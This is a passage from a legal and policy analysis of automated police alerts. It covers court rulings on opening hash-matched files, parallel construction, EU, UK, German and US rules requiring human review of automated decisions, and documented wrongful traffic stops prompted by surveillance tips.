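An application can also mislead by omission. In *United States v. Maher* (Raggi, 2024), a New York investigator told a judge that Google had reported an illegal image. Her affidavit did not mention that a computer had made the report or that nobody at Google had looked at the file. She had since opened the file and described what she saw, so the judge had good evidence of a crime. But the affidavit gave the judge no reason to ask whether the investigator should have gotten a warrant before opening it.

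Contrary evidence is perhaps the easiest item to leave out, because an investigator who believes the alert may not see it as contrary. In the Lowers investigation, the match was right and the internet address led to the correct house, in Chesapeake, Virginia. Police watched the house for four months, apparently without result, then searched it. They seized ten devices from a couple with two children aged 8 and 13, and found nothing illegal on them. The suspect was an older son who had moved to another state. A judge deciding whether to approve the search would have needed to know that the account had been active for less than half an hour, more than a year earlier, and that the surveillance had turned up nothing.

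Under Franks v. Delaware (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if police deliberately or recklessly misled the judge about something essential. That gives officers a reason to be candid, but only if the defendant can learn what they left out.

### More intrusion, more justification

In *Government Data Mining and the Fourth Amendment* (2008), the law professor Christopher Slobogin argued that the justification the government needs for each step should be roughly proportional to how intrusive that step is. Police would need little justification to check a public property record, more to examine someone's bank statements, and the most to search a home. Slobogin measured intrusiveness partly by asking members of the public to rate police methods, and they rated some searches of records as far more intrusive than the courts did.

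When a search has no suspect, there is no individual suspicion to measure. In later work, including *Virtual Searches* (2022), Slobogin applied the principle to predictive programs through their hit rate, the share of the people they flag who turn out to be guilty. If a stop required a 30 per cent chance of guilt, a program could support stops only if about 30 per cent of its alerts were right. He also wanted a legislature to authorise search programmes in advance if they would reach large numbers of innocent people.

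This approach is better than requiring a judge's approval at only one point. It would still be hard to apply when each step goes only a little further than the last, as in the Zayas case. A judge would then have to decide whether each step produced new evidence or reused the data behind the first alert.

The practical objection is that courts can't work as fast as machines. Google alone sent 547,875 reports of suspected child abuse material in 2020, according to Pan, or about 1,500 a day. If each report took a judge fifteen minutes, reviewing them all would take nearly fifty judges working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

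The real burden would be much smaller, since police do not pursue every report, and one application can cover many. Stephen Johnson's files led to nineteen reports, which the detective put in a single application. Even an enormous database may be searched only a small number of times. The National Security Agency reported that its analysts searched the call-record database for fewer than 300 phone numbers and other identifiers in 2012. From February 2014, the surveillance court approved each identifier in advance except in emergencies. Those were subject-based searches, but a pattern-based query is also a single request, however many records it covers.

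Speed is a more serious problem, but only in some kinds of cases. The files in the Lowers investigation existed for more than seven months before a detective opened any of them, and one sheriff's office let the report sit for half a year. Waiting a few hours for a judge would have made no difference there. But an officer who receives an alert about a passing car has perhaps a minute before it turns off the road. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court noted that judges in one area had approved emailed warrant requests in less than fifteen minutes, which would still be too slow for that officer.

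For live alerts, a judge would have to approve the rule in advance, including what the system looks for, how accurate it must be, and what officers may do when it flags someone. The judge would know nothing about the person flagged, so any check of the individual case would be left to an officer. Having a judge quickly review each alert instead would not necessarily be better, because a judge with ten minutes to consider a complicated model may approve the alert without much scrutiny.

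### Who may open a matched file?

The most developed case law on whether police need a judge's approval after a computer flags someone concerns file matching. At Google, an employee or contractor looks at an image and decides that it appears to be illegal. Software then turns the image into a short string of characters, called a hash value, that identifies it. Google stores the hash value and compares it with those of new uploads. When it finds a match, it reports the file to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the report to police.

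Federal law requires companies to report the material they find, but not to search for it. Courts therefore generally treat the scanning as a private search, to which the Fourth Amendment does not apply. The report also includes account details, so police usually start with a name or a good lead. By the time a detective gets the case, the first two points at which a judge could have intervened have passed.

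The remaining dispute is whether the detective may open the file without a warrant. Two older Supreme Court cases bear on it. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder, and called federal agents. The Court let the agents reopen the parcel because they were virtually certain to find nothing else significant. In Walter v. United States (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake, read the labels, and held a film up to the light but couldn't make out what it showed. The Court ruled that FBI agents went further than the company had when they projected the films.

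The federal appeals courts, each of which covers a region, have divided over which of these cases a file match resembles:

| Case | Appeals court | Warrant required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman (2016) | Tenth Circuit | Yes | The Center opened an email and three attachments that had not matched |
| Reddick (2018) | Fifth Circuit | No | Opening an exact match only confirmed what the company knew |
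| Miller (2020) | Sixth Circuit | No | Matching was highly reliable, and the defendant had not shown otherwise |
| Wilson (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Yes | The officer learned what the images showed |
| Maher (2024) | Second Circuit | Yes | The employee had looked at someone else's file |
| Lowers (March 2026) | Fourth Circuit | Yes | The same reasons as Maher, and no proof that the matching was reliable |
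| Brillhart (July 2026) | Eleventh Circuit | No | A person had already judged the same image |
| Johnson (July 2026) | D.C. Circuit | Undecided | The files may not have matched exactly |

The split is three to three on an exact match that nobody at the company has opened. That count excludes Ackerman because Neil Gorsuch's opinion did not decide what would have happened if the Center had opened only the matching attachment. The case still matters because it treated the Center as part of the government, or at least as its agent. Otherwise, the Center's staff could have opened files as freely as Google's.

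Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart*, gave the clearest argument against requiring a warrant. A person at Google had already looked at the image and classified it, and using the computer only meant that nobody had to do so again. When the Florida officer opened the file, she confirmed what Google had told her and learned nothing else important.

Raggi and Thacker answered that an officer who opens a file sees the image, whereas the report gives only its fingerprint and perhaps a category. Google does not appear to keep the original, so it could not have told police how many people were in the picture or what was happening. They also argued that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. A defendant can't object when Google looks at a stranger's file, so the government can't claim that this ended the defendant's privacy in his own file.

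The argument about the stranger's file seems weaker than the other. If two files are identical, someone who has seen one knows what is in the other, whoever owns it. But a judge can't know that they are identical without evidence about the software, and the courts have worked from different descriptions of Google's technology. In Newsom, the court relied on testimony that any alteration to a photograph changes its hash value. In both Maher and Lowers, a Google employee had stated that the system finds "exact or very similar" images. The courts may therefore disagree partly because they had different evidence about the software, as well as because they read Jacobsen differently.

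Inexact matches also raise the question that Pan left undecided. She knew of no court that had allowed police to open one without a warrant. Wisconsin's highest court came close in January 2026, when it narrowly held that police needed no warrant to open a 16-second video flagged by Snapchat's software, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The Center had confirmed the match by comparing the video with "visually similar" files that its staff had seen before, but nobody at Snapchat or the Center had watched the video itself.

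Courts can also avoid the matching question by finding that the user consented to the search. The Seventh Circuit did this in *United States of America v. Adam Blocker* (2026), holding that a Dropbox user had consented by accepting terms that let the company review his files. Thacker had rejected a similar argument two months earlier, comparing a Google account to a hotel room, where guests expect housekeeping but not the police. Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues asked the Supreme Court in October to take up Blocker's case, arguing in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that Chatrie had undermined the ruling. The defendant in the Wisconsin case had filed his own request in April, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

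These cases complicate the no-automatic-action rule because the human review is itself an intrusion. An officer checking a plate-reader alert looks at a photograph of a car on a public road, but an officer checking a file match opens a file from a private account, which might be an innocent family picture. But if nobody opens the file, the police may next search the house based on the match alone. The best order is probably to get a warrant to open the file, have a person look at it, and then get a second warrant for the account or the home. The first warrant should be easy to get, since Raggi thought a match might well be enough for probable cause.

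The warrant rule also gives companies a reason to open files before reporting them. In the Lowers case, Google's staff had opened 31 of the 156 matched files. Under Thacker's rule, the detective could have opened any of those 31 without a warrant, but she opened at least three of the others instead. If companies reviewed every matched file, police would have fewer reasons to go to a judge, but more employees would look through customers' files.

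Winning on this point did not help most of the defendants. Wilson's conviction was overturned, but the Maher court admitted the evidence because police had reasonably believed that they needed no warrant. The Lowers court admitted the evidence because months of further investigation, including the suspect's consent to a search of his phone and laptop, separated it from the initial unlawful search. In Johnson, a detective opened three or four files before a prosecutor raised the legal question. The detective then applied for a warrant, and the magistrate found probable cause but declined to sign because he thought no warrant was necessary. Pan held that the detective could rely on that advice. The rulings will matter more in later cases, since police in New York or Virginia can no longer plausibly say that the law is unsettled there.

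### When the court never hears about the alert

In August 2013 Reuters published documents about a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration that passed on tips from wiretaps, informants and a database of telephone records. According to the documents, agents were to leave the unit out of their affidavits and testimony and rebuild the case through ordinary police work. Agents called this "parallel construction", a term Laperruque later applied to car stops.

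When a data mining query leads to a traffic stop, the police report can begin with the traffic offence. Every sentence in the report may be true, but neither the judge nor the defence lawyer would learn about the query from it.

Officials defended the practice to Reuters as a lawful way to protect sources. Even when a traffic offence would justify the stop, the alert matters legally if the query was itself an unlawful search, which is more plausible since Chatrie. Evidence found through an unlawful search is admissible if police also obtained it from an independent source, but a stop that happened only because of the search isn't independent. The alert also matters if the program selected drivers by race, which the Constitution forbids even when there was a valid traffic offence.

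Johnson's case went differently because the detective told the magistrate in his second application that he had already opened some of the files, but left out what they showed. The appeals court could then examine whether the later permission was independent of the first look. It could not have done so if the detective had concealed that look.

Solove argued that secrecy is a particular problem for data mining. Officials want to hide the patterns they search for, because people who know a pattern can avoid it. But if the pattern is secret, the public can't judge whether it is fair, and a person it flags can't show that it is mistaken. Solove also thought predictions were harder to contest than accusations about the past. Someone accused of robbing a bank on Tuesday may have an alibi, but it is hard to prove that you won't commit a crime.

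The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold a model's details but a poor reason to hide that an alert existed, since drug couriers, for example, already know that police use plate readers. A judge can examine sensitive details in private, as judges sometimes do with informants' identities, but a judge working alone may miss a flaw that a defence expert would notice. Letting such an expert see the model under a court order not to disclose it would mostly solve that problem.

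A promise of disclosure is not enough. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to warrantless surveillance because the people suing could not show that the government had monitored them. The government had told the Court that it would notify defendants if it used evidence from the surveillance against them. Later that year, Justice Department officials discovered that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants, and the department began to send notices. A similar duty to disclose alerts would work better if police had to record in every case file whether an alert had contributed. Even then, drivers whom police stopped and released would learn nothing, because a duty to notify defendants does not cover people who are never charged.

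## Which laws already require a human to decide?

American courts mostly consider whether police had enough evidence. European and British data-protection law also restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions made about a person without meaningful human involvement. The 1995 European directive that Taipale quoted contained an early version of this restriction, but the directive did not apply to police work. The European Union extended the idea to policing in 2016.

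### The European police rule

Directive 2016/680 governs how police and prosecutors in the EU handle personal data. *Chapter II Principles* (2020), an archived copy of part of the directive, includes Article 11, which requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect that person. An arrest or a travel ban would plainly qualify. A roadside stop probably would too, since the driver has a legal duty to obey, but the directive doesn't list qualifying decisions.

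The exception is wide because a member state can authorise such decisions by law, and the only safeguard Article 11 requires that law to include is a right to obtain human intervention. People can use that right only once they know about the decision. A country could therefore let a computer suspend someone's driving licence, with no official involved until the person objects.

Article 11 is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion or health. Automated decisions may not rely on such data without suitable protective measures, and the article forbids profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of it. But the article does not define human intervention, so the text alone doesn't settle whether it is enough for an official to glance at a screen and click "confirm".

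### Airline passengers

Another directive from 2016 covers passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. Each country has a unit that checks bookings against police databases and against preset criteria for suspicious travel patterns. Under Article 6(5), staff must individually review every match "by non-automated means". Under Article 7(6), police and other authorities may not take a decision that seriously affects someone based only on the automated processing. Unlike Article 11, this rule has no exception for decisions that national law authorises.

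A Belgian human-rights group challenged the system in Ligue des droits humains. The CJEU (2022), the EU's highest court, upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were wrong matches. The court said the system's suitability "essentially depends" on this review working properly.

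Official error figures for a working counterterrorism system are rare, but this one has limits. It combines list matches with pattern matches, so it doesn't show which kind failed more often. It also measures only what reviewers concluded from a desk. Reviewers may have cleared some guilty people, but some of those they passed on were presumably innocent, so the share of flagged passengers who were really involved in serious crime could be well below one in six.

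The court also described in some detail what the review must involve:

- Reviewers may pass on a match only if they find something that can give rise to a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- They must work from clear, objective criteria and check whether the system is producing discriminatory results.
- The unit must document the reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful.
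- The authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's.

The criteria for suspicious travel must include circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. People affected by a decision must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence. The people affected must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. These requirements largely meet Solove's objection to secret patterns, at least for people who know that a match affected them.

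The ruling also bars self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. One reason was that the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. Another was that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, there is no known reason for the reviewer to check or the passenger to contest.

These reasons lead to different results for a model that is trained on old data, then frozen and approved by officials. Its criteria are arguably pre-determined, because they no longer change. But if the model is too complex for a reviewer to understand, freezing it doesn't make a match easier to contest. The safest reading is that an agency may use a frozen model only if the reviewer can see which facts produced the match. Brennan-Marquez wanted something similar from American police.

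### When a score is already the decision

An agency might avoid a ban on automated decisions by having one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The CJEU considered that possibility in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. Both could deny making an automated decision by saying that SCHUFA only supplied the score and a bank employee made the decision.

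The CJEU held that credit scoring was an automated decision, prohibited in principle, to the extent that banks gave the score a determining role. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the main difficulty was whether a score could count as a "decision". The court relied on the German judges' finding that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, so that a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

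The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which does not cover police investigations. But the wording of Article 11 is similar enough that courts may well apply the same reasoning to police. If a national agency's software flagged cars and local officers stopped nearly all of them without knowing why the software had flagged them, the flag would arguably be the decision, even though officers made the stops.

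An agency can apply this test by counting how often officers reject alerts. A very low rejection rate is a warning sign of rubber-stamping, but it isn't proof, because a careful reviewer should accept nearly all alerts if 99 in 100 are right. The agency could tell the two apart by adding some alerts it knows to be wrong and checking whether officers reject them.

### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. It does not ban AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

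It is unclear whether the Act's ban would cover a European version of the Westchester search. EU law defines profiling to include the evaluation of a person's movements, which suggests that it would. But the Act's preamble excludes tools that customs officers use to predict where drugs are likely to be, for example from known trafficking routes. A court would also have to decide whether a search with rules written by officers counts as AI. If the ban did apply, the exception would not protect the police, because they had no facts linking David Zayas to a crime before they ran the query.

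Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used by police. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking), and disregard or reverse the output. An officer must therefore be able to reject an alert, but for most systems the article doesn't require an officer to examine each one. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border agencies if it would be disproportionate.

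Article 26(10) applies when police use such a system on recorded footage. They generally need approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. In either case, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system.

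Articles 14 and 26(10) are not yet in effect for police systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for law enforcement to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date. Article 5's ban on adverse decisions based solely on live facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

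### Germany's limits on the search itself

Germany's Constitutional Court has focused on an earlier step, the police's decision to run the analysis. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link their databases and search them for connections. Hesse's police did this with software from the American company Palantir. The court accepted that such analysis could be lawful but found that both states allowed it too easily. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

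The court reasoned that linking old records can produce new knowledge about people, including witnesses and victims whose names are in police files. The intrusion is greater when police can use more kinds of data and more open-ended methods, especially software that learns its own patterns or assesses how dangerous a person is. For the most intrusive analysis, police need facts that point to a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. A legislature can set a lower threshold only if it strictly limits the data and the methods. This resembles Slobogin's proportionality principle, except that in Germany legislators must write the limits into the statute.

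Hesse passed a revised law in July 2023. Bavaria authorised similar analysis in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did so in November 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group that helped to bring the 2023 case, has challenged several of the newer laws, including Bavaria's. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court also limited the data available for such searches. It ruled that federal police could not keep accused people's records in a shared database as a precaution without first assessing whether those people were likely to be involved in further crimes.

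Under the German approach, a search of everybody's journeys for signs of drug running would be hard to justify, so fewer innocent people would be flagged. But the 2023 judgment offers little guidance on what an officer should do with an alert from a lawful search. A separate federal data protection law covers that and, like Article 11, permits solely automated adverse decisions only where a legal provision allows them.

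### The United Kingdom's change in 2026

Until recently, British law was close to Article 11. As first passed, the Data Protection Act 2018 barred police from taking a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless a law required or authorised it. If they took one, they had to tell the person in writing, and the person had a month to ask them to reconsider. *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a guide for police from the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to carefully analyse all the data. It also said that harmful decisions of this kind were rare in policing.

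The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced these provisions. A ministerial order, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026), brought the change fully into effect on 5 February 2026 and kept the old safeguards for decisions taken before that date.

| | Old police rule | Rule since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that use only ordinary data | Forbidden unless a law required or authorised them | Allowed with safeguards |
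| Decisions that use sensitive data | Forbidden unless a law required or authorised them | Forbidden without explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises them |
| Informing the person | Written notice of each decision | Information about the decision, unless an exemption applies |
| Human reconsideration | If the person asked within a month | If the person asks, or automatically if police rely on the exemption |

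Under the Data Protection Act 2018 as it now stands, the safeguards must let people learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO described the parallel change to the UK's general data law as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. For police, the effect depends on whether the data is sensitive. Facial recognition uses biometric data, which is sensitive, so a law would normally have to authorise a solely automated decision based on a face match. An alert about a car's journeys usually contains nothing sensitive, so the ban on solely automated decisions no longer covers decisions based on it.

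The exemption weakens the safeguards further by letting police omit any of them when necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security, among other reasons. Police must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. This makes sense for secretly adding a smuggler's car to a watch list, since telling the smuggler would defeat the purpose. Later review is much less useful for a stop or an arrest, because the harm is done before anyone reconsiders. The regulator's summary for police, ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), confirms that they may now make significant automated decisions "in more circumstances".

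### What counts as meaningful human involvement in Britain?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" but does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. According to the government's explanatory notes, ministers can make regulations specifying which cases count, so a future government could tighten or loosen the standard without a new Act.

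Draft guidance from the regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives more detail. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect the result
- be able to influence the result, with the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and other factors behind the decision.

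A human has to review every case before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked, and human involvement in designing the system does not count. An officer who stops a car only because a colleague passed on an alert would fail most of these tests, but an analyst who examined the journeys beforehand and had the power to cancel the request might pass them all.

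The ICO wrote the draft for organisations covered by the UK's general data law, not for police investigations. But the police provisions use the same phrase, so courts will probably interpret it similarly. The draft was still not final on 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Britain's intelligence services, including MI5, have a much easier test to meet than the police. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to "accept, reject or influence" them. The process therefore passes even if an officer who can reject decisions accepts every one, which would be a legal problem for the police.

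The ordinary law of arrest gives people in Britain some further protection, because a constable who arrests someone without a warrant must personally suspect that person on reasonable grounds. In O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (1996), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an order from a superior was not enough, although a short briefing could be. This is stricter than the American rule in Hensley, which lets an officer act on grounds known only to a colleague. An officer who knew only that a computer had flagged someone would struggle to defend an arrest, whatever data-protection law allowed. However, a uniformed officer may stop any vehicle on a road without suspecting the driver of anything.

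### The American patchwork

No general US federal statute gives people a right to a human decision, so the main limits on automated police action are the constitutional standards for stops, searches and arrests. The closest law to the no-automatic-action rule is the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which covers government payments. Under the Act, a federal agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing databases usually has to verify the information independently before it cuts someone's benefits. It must also notify the person and allow time for a reply.

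That law is fifteen years older than Taipale's article and in one way stricter than what he proposed in his 2007 testimony, because it normally requires independent verification. But it covers mainly benefits and federal employees' records, and it excludes searches by criminal investigators for evidence about a named suspect. A pensioner flagged by a database match as overpaid by $200 is therefore entitled to a check before the payments stop, while a driver flagged by a plate-reader network as a drug courier has no similar federal right before police pull them over.

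The most detailed American rules concern facial recognition. In June 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face match. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Before holding such a line-up, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and audit its earlier cases, and a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

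The line-up rule addresses the problem in Porcha Woodruff's case, where the victim's choice of photograph may only have repeated the software's mistake. Under the settlement, police would need evidence independent of Woodruff's face, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, before showing her picture to anyone.

State laws vary in how far they go:

- Washington's law of 2020 prevents police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires meaningful human review of decisions with legal effects, by trained people with authority to change them.
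- Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, allows a match to support probable cause only if additional evidence, obtained independently, backs it up.
- Virginia does not allow police to cite a match in a warrant application to show probable cause, although a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence.

Under Virginia's approach, if the application leaves out the match, a judge may not realise that a witness's identification came from a line-up built around it. Maryland's requirement of independent evidence seems better, provided that officers disclose where each piece came from.

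Since July 2025, Virginia has also had a rule that a plate-reader alert is not by itself reasonable suspicion for a stop. The officer must either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate, or the car's other identifying features, match the database entry. This would have protected Denise Green, whose plate the camera misread. It would do less for a driver whose plate was listed because of a pattern of journeys, since the plate would match.

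The main policy for federal agencies is an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. It applies extra rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect. Many law-enforcement uses qualify. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their effects, train their users and arrange suitable human oversight, or stop using them.

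"Principal basis" is a better trigger than "solely", because an agency can't avoid the policy by having someone approve each result. But agencies decide what oversight is suitable, senior officials can grant waivers, national security systems are exempt, and a president can replace the memo without asking Congress. The policy also doesn't bind county police departments, so it would not have applied to the officers who stopped Zayas.

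### A human decision or independent evidence?

Most of these laws regulate either who decides or what evidence the decision needs. For example, an analyst might spend an hour on an alert about a car, reading every journey behind it. The analyst finds no other evidence but concludes that the driver is probably a courier, and police stop the car. The stop is acceptable under a ban on solely automated decisions, because a competent person examined the case and could have rejected it. It would still break a rule that requires independent evidence, because the analyst has only the journeys that the computer picked out.

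| Rule | Must a person decide before anything happens? | Is other evidence required? | Can another law set it aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU police directive, Article 11 | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU passenger records, Article 7(6) | Yes | The reviewer must find grounds for suspicion | No exception in the text |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(10), from December 2027 | Yes | Probably | No exception in the text |
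| UK police rule | Only for sensitive data | No | Yes |
| Detroit settlement | Yes | Yes | Binding only on Detroit, for a limited time |
| Virginia plate-reader law | Yes | Independent suspicion, or a check of the plate or car | Only if Virginia changes it |

The no-automatic-action rule is broader than a ban on solely automated decisions because a person's approval doesn't necessarily satisfy it. If an alert may not "by itself" lead to a stop, the reviewer needs a reason besides the computer's flag. That reason might be new evidence, such as a witness. On a more lenient reading, it could be the facts behind the alert, if they would seem suspicious to an officer who noticed them without a computer. The analyst's hour of work would satisfy the lenient reading only if the journeys themselves would seem suspicious to such an officer.

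Data-protection bans apply to almost any kind of automated decision, including a refused loan or a lost benefit, while the stricter American rules each cover one technology. Detroit's settlement, for example, would not prevent an arrest based on a gunshot detector or a pattern of bank transfers.

The AI Act's wording may offer a way to combine the two. An officer who thinks carefully about a face match and then makes an arrest has arguably taken a decision "based solely on the output" of the software, even though the decision was not "based solely on automated processing". A legislature could also apply the AI Act's phrase to plate readers, travel records and payments. It would then have to define "other evidence", and Detroit's line-up rule shows how precise that definition may need to be.

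## What has happened when police acted on automated alerts?

A ban on solely automated decisions would have prevented few of the mistaken stops and arrests that reporters and courts have documented in the United States. In each case below, at least one person saw the alert before police acted on it. The cases differ in what that person knew about the alert and what they checked.

### Suspicious journeys

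The US Border Patrol runs the best-documented programme for detecting suspicious driving. Tau and Burke reported that it began about a decade ago and now covers drivers far from the border, including people travelling to and from Chicago and Detroit. Cameras, many of them hidden in roadside barrels, record passing plates, and software flags unusual journeys. Agents have stopped people for making short trips to the border region, using back roads and driving rental cars. An agent who finds a flagged journey suspicious can ask local police to stop the car, and the police then look for a traffic violation to justify the stop. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the federal tip.

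One such tip concerned Alek Schott, a Houston resident who travelled to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for work in March 2022. Federal agents knew that he had spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from Mexico and had met a woman there in the morning. She was a colleague, and they drove to a business meeting. The tip reached deputies in Bexar County through a WhatsApp group. According to WCBM's *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (2026), the deputy who acted on it, Joel Babb, knew the sender only as "Kiki" and believed he worked at an intelligence centre in Laredo.

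So somebody had looked at Schott's journey quite closely. But the agents seem to have treated the woman at the hotel as a sign of smuggling, when she was the innocent reason for the trip. Babb, who knew even less, testified that federal agents watched travel patterns and had "a lot of toys", which suggests he couldn't have judged how good the tip was.

Babb pulled Schott over for supposedly drifting across the line at the edge of the road, though Schott's own dashboard camera showed that he had stayed in his lane. Babb questioned him for ten minutes before calling for a drug dog, according to Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025). Schott had refused a search, but the deputies said that the dog had alerted, and they searched the truck and found nothing illegal. Schott's lawsuit, the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory,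 Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), alleged that the deputies had emptied every bag and compartment onto the floor.

On 28 September 2026, a federal jury took about three hours to find Bexar County liable. It awarded Schott $76, apparently a dollar for each minute of the stop. The decision centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, according to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026). *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* (Fox, 2026) called the verdict an indictment of "the modern mass surveillance dragnet", which is broader than what the jury decided.

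The jury therefore didn't decide whether a travel pattern can justify a stop. If Schott had crossed the line, the initial stop would probably have been lawful, whatever Babb's motive. Under Rodriguez v. United States (2015), Babb would still have needed reasonable suspicion to keep him waiting for a dog. Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice titled their announcement *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), but an award of damages does not itself end a programme. The complaint also asked for a court order against the county's practice, which is for the judge to decide.

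Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo's case shows that an unsuccessful search can still end in an arrest. In February 2025 he was driving a pickup and trailer to Brownsville, Texas, for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico. The Border Patrol told police in Kingsville that the vehicle might contain contraband, and an officer stopped it for going 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which turned up several thousand dollars in cash but no contraband. His supervisor said the money was customers' payment for deliveries. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime.

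Prosecutors never charged him, and they eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the vehicle. The company's owner estimated the legal fees at $20,000. The cash was evidence that the cameras could not have supplied, but the officer found it only because of the tip, and he probably judged it more harshly because he already thought he was dealing with a smuggler. A call to the company before the arrest might have resolved the suspicion.

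Grace Knowles had a much milder experience when an officer stopped her in September 2025. He told her he was "not a regular cop" but part of the FBI, according to the account Stanley published. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, added that he showed her a map of where cameras had recorded her car. Unlike Babb, he had therefore seen the data behind the alert. But he misread the lack of any record in New Orleans, which may mean only that she never passed a camera there.

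Software also selects drivers by their finances. Laperruque cites a September 2026 report by Joseph Cox of 404 Media on the Department of Homeland Security's "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams," which flag people for stops and searches because of how they handle money. As with the driving alerts, the true reason for the stop came out only later. Flagging people this way could easily pick out those with ordinary reasons to deal in cash, like the customers of Gutierrez Lugo's employer.

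### What do these searches find?

Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said their use is governed by "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework," federal law and the Constitution, but declined to describe particular uses, citing national security. Four days after the investigation was published, Markey (2025), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the agency asking for details.

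People who have worked with these tips disagree about how often they lead to contraband. One former Border Patrol agent in California said that 85 per cent of the searches found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another region knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

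If the agent is right, 15 of every 100 drivers searched were carrying nothing illegal. The figure is 90 if Babb's remark applies to such tips, but he may have meant all of his unit's searches, including those not prompted by a federal tip. Both men were speaking from memory. The Border Patrol could largely settle the question by publishing how many stops it requested and how many led to a seizure. Instead, it has tried to keep the programme out of court records, and former officials said it had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing its cameras.

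Greenwood reports that Flock Safety, a company that sells plate readers to police, claims to have supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. More than 40 per cent of the customers it surveyed said its technology had helped recover at least half of the stolen vehicles found in their areas. The customers who answered may not be typical, and a system can "support" an investigation without making much difference to it. Still, finding stolen cars is a benefit, and thousands of cameras probably help.

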